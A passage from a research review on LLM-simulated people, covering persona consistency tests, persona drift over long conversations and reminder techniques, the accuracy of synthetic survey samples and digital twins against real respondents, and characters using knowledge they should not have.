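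Sabour and colleagues therefore write the conditions for change into the persona. Their simulated client has a level of trust in the therapist, which starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange. The scale comes from a study of 212 real counselling sessions. Every memory has a trust threshold. The client will mention early on that they have trouble getting out of bed, but needs much more trust to talk about a childhood rejection. If the therapist asks too soon about a sensitive memory, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back.

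Experts and LLM judges rated these clients as more realistic than those of earlier simulators. The design also allows a more useful definition of consistency. If Henry had such thresholds, his confession would be consistent only once the therapist had earned enough trust. The difficulty is then in setting the thresholds, which a language model does.

### A persona under interrogation

Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, test a persona with three interrogation techniques from a declassified 1954 CIA report on the Hungarian secret police. They ask follow-up questions that build on earlier answers, check claims against outside facts, and ask the same questions again later.

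GPT-5 first asks the persona ten questions from a large international survey, on topics such as birth year, education, work and children. It then asks 40 more, each based on the persona's earlier answers. A persona that claims to have a job may have to name the employer, then the manager, the office's location and the route to work. Another model picks out claims that a web search can check, for example that a university offers a particular course. Finally, GPT-5 repeats the opening questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluates the transcript, and it agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another.

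The internal consistency score combines two figures. Cooperativeness, S_c, is the share of turns with a substantive answer, and non-contradiction, S_n, is the share of later turns that don't conflict with anything said before. The score is their harmonic mean,

IC = 2 S_c S_n / (S_c + S_n),

which is low if either figure is low, so a persona can't score well by dodging every question. External consistency combines two other figures in the same way: how often the persona makes claims that a search can check, and how rarely the search refutes them. Retest consistency is the share of opening questions that get the same answer the second time.

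Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight systems. For comparison, 63 people took the same 40-to-60-minute interview, answering as themselves. These participants had recruited one another, and they were mostly in their twenties to forties and disproportionately Korean. The table shows the human group and six of the eight systems.

| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
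|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Abdulhai and colleagues' trained model | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

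None of the eight systems matched people on all three scores. Abdulhai and colleagues' trained model contradicted itself slightly less often than the human participants did, but only a fifth of its answers were substantive. Many of the rest were irrelevant, and irrelevant answers seldom contradict anything. When the opening questions were asked again, the model gave the same answer to only 14% of them, although its first answers were still in the conversation.

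This result weakens the case for rewarding prompt-to-line consistency alone, since a judge that sees a line without the question before it can't detect that the line fails to answer it. But the result doesn't prove that the training caused the evasiveness, because Kim and colleagues didn't interrogate the same Llama model before training. The training conversations were also friendly chats, lessons and therapy sessions, very different from 50 probing questions. Kim and colleagues point out that the two lowest-scoring groups were both fine-tuned, but five of the other systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, and that difference could explain much of the gap in scores.

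The long interview also exposes contradictions that comparing two lines would miss. One persona named a spouse, later said that someone of that name had died in 2004, and then dated the wedding to 2018. These statements conflict only when all three are taken together. Abdulhai and colleagues' line-to-line formula compares lines in pairs. In practice their judge reads the whole history, but it has to list individual lines that conflict with the new one, so it could easily miss a case like this.

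Kim and colleagues' test would not detect the inconsistency if a simulated patient with depression turned cheerful after two exchanges, as long as his birth year and employer stayed the same. The researchers leave out personality, preferences and manner of speech because real people combine traits that seem to conflict.

### More consistent than a person

A simulated person can get a perfect consistency score and still be a poor imitation of a human. One of Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated students got full marks for prompt-to-line consistency in a lesson on Napoleon. His persona described him as learning by proposing real-world case studies, but he never proposed one. He also sounded like a chatbot, beginning his first line with "Sure, here's a brief response".

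Even people describing their own lives contradicted themselves in about 6% of turns in Kim and colleagues' study, and five of the eight systems did so less often. The external score isn't a simple measure of realism. Character.ai beat the human group on it by making many checkable claims, although searches refuted a larger share of them.

Sometimes there is no detailed persona to check against, for example when a developer wants to simulate a user known only from one short chat. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) have the simulated user fill in a personality questionnaire, then choose what to do in 30 situations and answer 18 open questions in writing. They score all three on the same six traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, and correlate what the simulated user reports with how it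 behaves.

They also tested this on 75 public figures and fictional characters whose personalities an online community had rated. The average correlation ranged from 0.74, when the model had only raw dialogue, to 0.92, when the persona listed the traits. The characters whose behaviour best matched their questionnaires also tended to best match the community's ratings, so this consistency is somewhat related to accuracy. But all the answers come from the same model, and Zhang and colleagues caution that a high correlation doesn't establish that the simulated user resembles a human.

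A more direct solution is to take human consistency as the target instead of the maximum. Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, use a collection of conversations between people who had been given short personas. Their measure of consistency concerns style: how well a program can tell whether two pieces of text come from the same persona. If C_sim is the simulator's result and C_ref the human one, the score is

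1 − |C_sim − C_ref| / C_ref,

so a simulator loses as much for being 8% more consistent than people as for being 8% less. This happened to Qwen3 1.7B, whose speakers were easier to recognise by their style than the human ones, and which scored 0.919.

Bao and colleagues score naturalness in the same way, from how well each line follows the one before and how rarely speakers contradict their personas or themselves. Qwen3 14B's simulated conversations ranked first of ten sets for consistency and ninth for naturalness. Across all ten, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.6, so the simulators closest to people on one measure tended to be further from them on the other. Ten sets are too few to establish a general trade-off, and two of them came from the same older method, but they show that a good consistency score can't replace a test of whether the conversation resembles a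 human one. Training methods that reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a person aim for that resemblance.

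## Does a persona fade over a long conversation, and do reminders restore it?

Experiments that measure the same simulated person at several points in a conversation mostly find that the persona fades. A consistency score averaged over the whole conversation can't distinguish this fading from a persona that was weak throughout. Reminders slow this persona drift, but none of the five kinds that researchers compared in 2026 stopped it.

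### Eight rounds with LLaMA-2

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). One might be told to reply in French and the other to respond "with lots of joy". Other prompts specified a character, facts to remember or a format for answers.

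To test a copy at a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the transcript, replaced the partner's message with a preset question and had the copy answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test answers never entered the conversation, so they couldn't influence it. Luo and Laban later based their drift measure on this method.

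Across 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less as each conversation went on, and the drift was already significant within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably because the partner's messages contained many examples of the behavior that prompt asked for. Simulated customers who start talking like the seller may be drifting in a similar way.

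Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If αᵢ is the weight on token i, the system prompt's share is

π = Σ αᵢ, summed over the tokens of the system prompt.

In a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, π stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a message but dropped sharply between one of its messages and the next. The researchers' remedy, split-softmax, replaces π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1:

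αᵢ′ = αᵢ × πᵏ / π for the system prompt, and αᵢ′ = αᵢ × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for everything else.

With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.16 becomes 0.4.

Split-softmax and repeating the system prompt during the conversation both made LLaMA-2-70B follow its instructions more steadily, but both also lowered its score on a general knowledge test. When the two methods lowered the score by about the same amount, split-softmax worked better in the early rounds and repetition worked better in the later ones.

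This doesn't prove that declining attention causes drift, because extra attention to the instructions could help whatever the cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a correlation.

### A hundred rounds

Both speakers in that experiment were models, so the effect of length could not be separated from the partner's influence. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this by putting prepared questions to seven newer models for more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters. In one kind of conversation the questions were about the character, and in the other they were ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

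An LLM judge found that the characters' knowledge, style and ability to stay in role all declined, and that they declined faster when the user made ordinary requests. The models gradually went back to answering as they did without a persona. Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant" after 102 rounds of questions about the character's life. Personas also faded in larger models, but less. No conversation filled more than about three-quarters of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), so the persona description was always available.

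The content of a conversation seems to matter as well as its length. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite kind of drift, in which ordinary AI assistants lose their usual manner during long coding sessions and start to state personal preferences. In 57 real sessions, the change was present by the first tenth of the session and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, but meaningless filler did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted strongly and GPT-6 hardly at all. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used models' internal activity to measure drift, and found it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy and little in coding. The two papers disagree about coding, perhaps because they measured different things, but neither supports the claim that every persona fades at a steady rate.

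### Describing a persona and showing it

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared what simulated people report about themselves with how they behave. Seven models played people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) and talked about their workday with a neutral listener for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the simulated person filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire. Three LLM judges, who hadn't seen the persona, filled in the observer's version from the transcript. Scores could range from 0 to 36.

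Between turns 6 and 18, the average self-rating of people with strong symptoms barely changed, from 28.2 to 28.4, but the judges' score fell from 17.5 to 14.0. For people with moderate symptoms, the self-rating stayed at 16.8 while the judges' score fell from 13.2 to 10.8. Among those with strong symptoms, the judges' score fell least for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points) and most for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points).

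A test that questions a simulated person directly can therefore miss the fading. Stable self-ratings are also weaker evidence of a lasting persona than they seem, because the persona description is still in the prompt when the model fills in the questionnaire. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, a follow-up by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), gives another reason to doubt self-ratings. Models told only "You are a student" rated themselves at 18.2, although judges saw few ADHD symptoms in their writing (4.4). Models given moderate ADHD symptoms rated themselves about the same (18.0).

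The follow-up also compared two kinds of conversation about a school day, each with nine exchanges. The judges' score for students with strong symptoms fell by 4.0 points when a friend asked whatever questions came up, but by only 0.1 when the questions were fixed. The fixed questions asked students to imagine a long lecture, describe group work and report on their homework.

Length alone doesn't easily explain this result, because both kinds of conversation had the same number of exchanges. The persona evidently still affected the model's answers when a question called for it. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that free conversations may have moved on to subjects where symptoms didn't come up. A real student who has just told a friend about losing a worksheet wouldn't keep repeating it either. Neither experiment measured how much the score would fall for real people with ADHD, so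 some of the decline may be realistic.

### From a reminder to a tailored instruction

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested reminders on simulated customers in τ-bench, the customer-service test. At each turn, they measured how far the simulator's probabilities for the next words diverged from those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised an LLM judge's scores by 16 to 27%.

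They also argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of building up. In a separate rewriting task, they fitted the equation

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ,

where Dₜ is the divergence at turn t. They interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. However, b would also be about −1 if divergence varied at random around a constant level, and their estimates without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The data are therefore consistent with no build-up over a few turns, but they don't establish a restoring force. A constant distance from GPT-4.1 also doesn't mean that a persona is holding, because the simulator may have been off target from the start.

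*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on personas directly, using 1,200 conversations in which a student tells a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played two personas, a student with strong ADHD symptoms and one with moderate symptoms. The personas differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes". Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 by each speaker.

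After every four turns, all four models acted as judges and rated the student's behaviour in those turns on 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3. The judges didn't see the persona. Averaging their totals gave a score between 0 and 54 at each of seven checkpoints.

The researchers compared three kinds of message, which the student's model saw only while writing its next reply:

- **The full persona.** The message repeated the whole description.
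- **A short reminder.** Two sentences told the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflected it.
- **A tailored instruction.** Another model, the monitor, read the persona, the last four turns and a table that compared the student's current score on each symptom with its score at the first checkpoint. It then wrote two to four sentences on what the student should show more or less of.

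With fixed timing, the message came after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. With triggered timing, it could come after any checkpoint from 2 to 6, but only if the total had moved about 4.3 points or more from its value at the first checkpoint. The tailored instruction was tested only with triggered timing.

| Message | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline after checkpoint 2 | Reduction in total fall |
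|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – | – |
| Full persona, fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% | 34% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% | 33% |
| Short reminder, fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% | 20% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% | 20% |
| Tailored instruction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% | 61% |

Without any message, the students lost almost three-quarters of their initial score. A change of subject is a less likely explanation here than in the earlier experiments, because the friend had instructions to keep the conversation on lectures, group work and homework. But the students may have run out of new symptoms to mention.

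Triggered timing gave no clear overall advantage over fixed timing. It also used more messages, with the typical conversation receiving four repetitions of the persona or five short reminders, compared with three under the fixed schedule. A triggered message can arrive only after the student has drifted, while a fixed message can arrive earlier.

Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when Leins and colleagues analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately. For moderate symptoms, the short reminder was not clearly better than no message.

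Each message had only a brief effect. Under the fixed schedule, scores dropped by about five points between checkpoints without a message and changed by less than one point between checkpoints with one. The five-point figure includes the steep initial decline, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The last checkpoint came immediately after a message, which makes the final scores look better than those a few turns earlier. In a follow-up with five fixed messages instead of three, scores were 3.4 to 4.6 points higher at the sixth checkpoint but at most slightly higher at the end.

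Leins and colleagues didn't test a control message without persona content, so some of the benefit might come from any interruption. Ding and colleagues included one. Their short reminder restored the assistant's usual manner in nearly every model, but it was no better than a similar exchange that didn't mention the persona at getting models to keep to a required output format.

### How good is the 87%?

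The 87% is the reduction in the rate of decline after the second checkpoint, when the messages could begin to have an effect. That is a reasonable measure of the instruction's effect, but it leaves out the earlier drop. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with the tailored instruction and by 19.9 without any message, a 61% smaller drop. The instruction slowed the fading but did not restore the students to their starting level.

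A more serious problem is that the monitor wrote its instructions from the same 18 items the judges used for scoring. If the judges score fidgeting lower than at the first checkpoint, the monitor instructs the student to fidget, the student mentions a bouncing leg, and the judges raise the score, whether or not the student has become more convincing. A stricter test would base the monitor's instructions on half the items and score the student on the other half, or have people who know students with ADHD judge the conversations.

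The target is also questionable because it comes from the simulated student's own first two messages. A model that opens by listing every symptom in its description will score highly, and the monitor will then push it to stay at that level. The researchers didn't compare the target with real students' conversations or measure whether the corrected dialogue sounded natural.

The four judges agreed closely, but they were the same models that played the students, and similar ratings from several models may reflect a shared mistake. In *Stable Personas*, LLM judges agreed well with five psychologists, but on 20 written accounts of a workday rather than short stretches of conversation.

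Leins and colleagues treated the tailored instruction as exploratory. Unlike the other messages, it drew on the recent conversation, the ratings and a second model. There was also no version with fixed timing, so the experiment can't show which of these differences produced the advantage. The advantage appeared for both strong and moderate symptoms and at every checkpoint from the third onwards, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that prompting can keep particular behaviours visible, but the evidence that it produces a more faithful student is weak.

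### Without access to the weights

Researchers who use a commercial model can't apply split-softmax or train the model for consistency with reinforcement learning. They can start by running a few conversations without correction and rating the behaviour at several points, since the simulated person's questionnaire answers would probably look stable even if its behaviour changed. Keeping conversations short helps only partly, because in Leins and colleagues' experiment, roughly eight of the 20 points lost without reminders had already gone by the eighth turn.

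The easiest correction is to repeat the full persona on a fixed schedule, in a message that the other speaker doesn't see. Every eight turns is probably not often enough, because the effect is so brief. An obvious next step is to repeat it before every reply, which Leins and colleagues didn't test. If both speakers are models, Luo and Laban's relabelling of the transcript also requires only a change to the input.

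Questions can also give the simulated person regular chances to show the persona. For example, a teacher-training exercise could return to group work or homework at set points. But the questions may prompt the symptoms the researcher is measuring, and a conversation with too many of them starts to resemble an interview.

A tailored instruction makes sense when the researcher can specify the right behaviour in advance and has a separate way to check the result. For a simulated student, the researcher could use recordings of real students to set the target, including how often the student should return to a difficulty they have already discussed.

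## Do simulated people answer like the groups they are meant to represent?

Samples of simulated people often come close to a population's average answer but don't accurately reflect how much people vary or how far groups differ. Keeping each simulated person in character doesn't prevent this, because a sample can misrepresent a group even when every member gives a believable answer.

### How a sample fails without a wrong answer

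Suppose ten younger and ten older residents of a town rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that the town should ban cars from its centre. Two language models then answer on behalf of the same twenty people. The table shows how many in each group chose each answer. The numbers are invented.

| Sample and group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, younger | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.27 |
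| Humans, older | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.27 |
| Stereotyped sample, younger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Stereotyped sample, older | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Flattened sample, younger | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.54 |
| Flattened sample, older | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

The overall average is 3.0 in all three samples, so a researcher who checked only that figure would accept either model. No single answer looks wrong, since many real young people would choose 4. But in the stereotyped sample the gap between the age groups grows from 0.6 to 2.0 points, and no young person opposes the ban. In the flattened sample the gap shrinks to 0.2, and nobody feels strongly.

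With two groups of equal size, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + (d/2)²,

where d is the gap between the group averages. For the humans this is 1.61 + 0.09 = 1.70. For the stereotyped sample it is 0.20 + 1.00 = 1.20, and for the flattened sample 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.30. Both models therefore produce too little variety overall, although one exaggerates the difference between young and old and the other almost removes it.

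### Good averages, bad subgroups

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the demographic backstories of real participants in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. The synthetic answers correlated with human ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). A year later, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues warned against replacing respondents in this way. According to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), synthetic answers can match some of a survey's overall figures but differ from it in how much they vary and in regression results, which describe how strongly one thing, such as income, predicts another.

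Simulated people match real respondents much better on some questions than on others. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025) generated 189,696 synthetic profiles and compared them with a Chilean opinion survey. Accuracy exceeded 0.90 on questions about trust but varied widely on the rest. The match was best for people aged 45 to 59.

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has run several tests on American respondents. In the first, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the company turned the demographics and party of 1,500 respondents into short personas and had GPT-4o mini predict their answers on approval of Donald Trump, voting intention and a new question about housing rules. Morris and Leff (2026) recall in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that such samples came within four percentage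 points of the real results on common political questions, but only because many errors in subgroups cancelled out.

FlowingData, a statistics blog, quotes Verasight's figures for several models, whose estimates of Trump approval and voting intention were off by between 4 and 23 percentage points. The error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic subgroups and reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of people did.

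In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by the same team, reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups, and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions. The stereotyped sample in the invented survey has the same faults, with nearly everyone in a group giving the same answer.

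An election is a harder test of the overall average, because the result can't be in a model's training data before the vote. In 14 Senate races in 2026, synthetic data had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls on the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. (This measure gives extra weight to large misses.) The synthetic data was less accurate than polling, but not absurdly so, and these figures don't measure its accuracy for groups within each state.

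Repeating a synthetic survey doesn't reveal these errors, because a model can give the same wrong answers each time. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, GPT-5.4's simulated people had a test–retest reliability of 0.93, meaning they gave almost the same answers when asked again. A larger sample doesn't help either. The usual margin of error for a survey of 10,000 people is about one point, but it covers only random variation in who answers. If the model is eight points off for a group, it will still be eight points off after 10,000 simulated answers.

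### Digital twins of 1,784 people

Demographics give a model little information about any individual, so an obvious remedy is to give it much more. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this on 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers put all of one person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt to create that person's digital twin. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies in which people and their twins answered the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

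For each outcome, the accuracy score was

1 − (average distance between a person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
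|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographics raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation improved but stayed low.

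Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every simulated answer is one point off, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. A company could get some use from such twins in identifying which customers are more likely to buy, but could not rely on them to estimate how many will.

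The twins' low correlation is partly due to the difficulty of the task. The researchers trained a conventional statistical model on people's real answers to each new question, using the same 500 earlier answers as input. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The digital twins were given no answers to the new questions, yet they did as well as the statistical model did when it was trained on about 180 people. Their correlation of 0.197 therefore means that they imitate individuals poorly, but it is a fair result for a method that needs no new data. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't beat the best version of GPT-4.1, which reached 0.232 when the researchers removed most of the randomness from its answers.

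### Five distortions

The funhouse mirrors in the title refer to five ways in which the twins distorted people. The twins' answers varied less than human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A full twin's answer was also closer to that of a model that knew nothing about the person (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252 away).

The second distortion is stereotyping. Full twins were even closer to simulations based only on demographics, at a distance of 0.132, so the model seems to have relied on age, party and income despite having much more information about each person. This test and the previous one are somewhat harsh, because people's answers shift from day to day and two simulations from one model share its tendencies. Even a good twin might therefore resemble another simulation more than the person it is based on. Twins that vary too little are still a bad sample,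 whatever the cause.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias and suspect that the training data contains more text from such people.

The fourth distortion is that the twins' opinions differed in consistent directions from those of the people they represented. The twins were more inclined to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A government that used twins to gauge public reaction to automated hiring would probably underestimate the resistance.

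Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. On questions with correct answers, they tended to show perfect knowledge. They also failed to reproduce some well-known human biases, such as a tendency to favour the middle option in a set. They did show a strong effect in a famous experiment on defaults, which tests whether people stay with an option already selected for them, but they showed no effect in a new version, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. Replicating a classic study is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will predict the results of a new one.

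### What a two-hour interview buys

Park, who led the Smallville study, reported better results with a different kind of information. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. An AI interviewer asked them aloud about their life stories and their views on social issues, and asked follow-up questions. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. They repeated the survey, test, games and experiments two weeks later to measure how consistent their own answers were.

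In the first version of this work, the simulated people were 85% as accurate on the General Social Survey as participants' own repeat answers. The researchers have since rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5:

| Method | Same answer as the participant |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
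| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the calculation that gives 85%, a program that gave everyone the most common answer would be 75% as accurate as the participants themselves (59.3 / 79.5), and adding demographics would raise that by only one point. Using interviews and survey answers together brings it to 92%, a large improvement over 75%.

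Removing a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries reduced it even less, so the benefit came almost entirely from what people said rather than how they said it.

Richer information helped Park and colleagues much more than it helped Peng and colleagues, most likely because it was more closely related to the questions the simulated people had to answer. Park and colleagues' interviews covered religion, family, work and politics, as does the General Social Survey. They removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still explicitly contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and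 colleagues built their twins from 500 answers that had much less to do with the twins' tasks, such as sharing a news article or rating a creative idea.

The economic games support this explanation. Participants had to decide how much money to keep or share, which the interviews rarely addressed, and the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys combined, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). The simulated players chose too rationally, whatever information the model was given about them. Claude Opus 5.5 also did poorly on the games, so newer models can't fully explain Park and colleagues' better results.

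Better information about each person reduced some of the faults Peng and colleagues found. Simulations based on demographics matched the model's default answers, given without any information about the person, 75% of the time and the real person's answers only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the default answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time. The difference in accuracy between education groups also shrank, from 6.9 to 2.7 points.

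### Too similar and too different

Studies disagree about how simulated people misrepresent groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models portray members of an identity group as too alike. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that models make groups look more similar than they are, particularly in attitudes and most of all for religion and ethnic origin. The Pew study instead found exaggerated differences.

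These findings are compatible if a model gives each simulated person the most likely answer for someone of that kind. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. A model that always picks the most likely answer will show 100% support in the first group and 0% in the second, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If support is instead 75% and 55%, the real gap is still 20 points, but the model will show 100% support in both groups and no gap. Real models are less extreme, but the same tendency can exaggerate a difference on one question and erase it on another. It would also produce the nearly universal answers that Pew found.

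The word "flattened" also has two meanings. It can mean that the members of a group are too alike or that the groups are too alike, and the first can happen while the groups move further apart. Park and colleagues' data contain an example, with political ideology in place of age:

| Measure on the General Social Survey | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
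| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When the simulated people were based on demographics alone, their answers varied too little and their politics predicted those answers too well. The variance linked to ideology can be estimated roughly by multiplying the squared correlation between ideology and answers by the variance of the answers. If every question is treated as average and the participants' variance is set to 1, the result is 0.26² × 1², or 0.07, for the participants and 0.57² × 0.70², or 0.16, for the simulation. The remaining variance is 0.93 for the participants and 0.33 for the simulation, which is almost two-thirds lower. The simulation therefore exaggerated the division between liberals and conservatives and understated the disagreement among people with similar politics. Interviews and surveys reduced both faults but did not eliminate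 them.

Simulated samples with too little spread also exaggerate experimental effects, because researchers often divide the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, demographic simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and using interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9. A researcher who planned a real experiment using effect sizes from either kind of simulation would recruit far too few people.

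*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how closely simulated answers follow a person's demographic profile. The researchers estimated the expected human answer for each profile and correlated it with the answers people and models gave. The correlation was 0.436 for people, 0.586 for Gemini and 0.549 for GPT-5 mini, so the models followed the profile more closely than people did. The models' answers correlated less well with those of the individuals they were meant to match, at 0.279 for Gemini and 0.259 for GPT-5 mini. Using the expected answer itself as the prediction would give a higher correlation, 0.436.

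Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

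Ratto also found that models erased differences in lived experience, such as access to services. This is hard to reconcile with *Necessary for What?*, in which models preserved differences in people's circumstances but lost differences in their attitudes. The studies may disagree because they used different surveys and profiles, but for now nobody can predict from the type of question alone which way a model will err. Researchers also can't correct the results by widening or narrowing every gap by the same amount.

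A simple comparison would catch many of these failures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes scoring every simulation against a lookup table of what people with the same demographics usually answer. Ratto used a simpler baseline that assigned every group the survey's overall average. Although this baseline contains no information about groups, it was more accurate than the models' answers for each group. The models did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, who are often the people a survey most needs to reach.

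## Do simulated characters use knowledge they should not have?

Simulated characters often use information that the model has but the character could not know, even when the model can correctly answer a direct question about what the character knows. Researchers call this character hallucination, which *TimeChara* (2024), an early test, defines as knowledge that contradicts a character's identity or place in history. A simulated pupil who easily solves the fractions he is supposed to struggle with has the same fault.

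Ruth, the simulated patient with a cough, could make three kinds of error. She might explain how to tell a tumour from a scar on a scan, because the model was trained on medical textbooks. She might mention a diagnosis that is in her prompt but that the doctor hasn't told her yet. Or she might describe an X-ray from last year that the model made up. These errors need different remedies. For example, a developer can delete the diagnosis from the prompt but can't delete the model's medical knowledge.

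### Facts from outside the story

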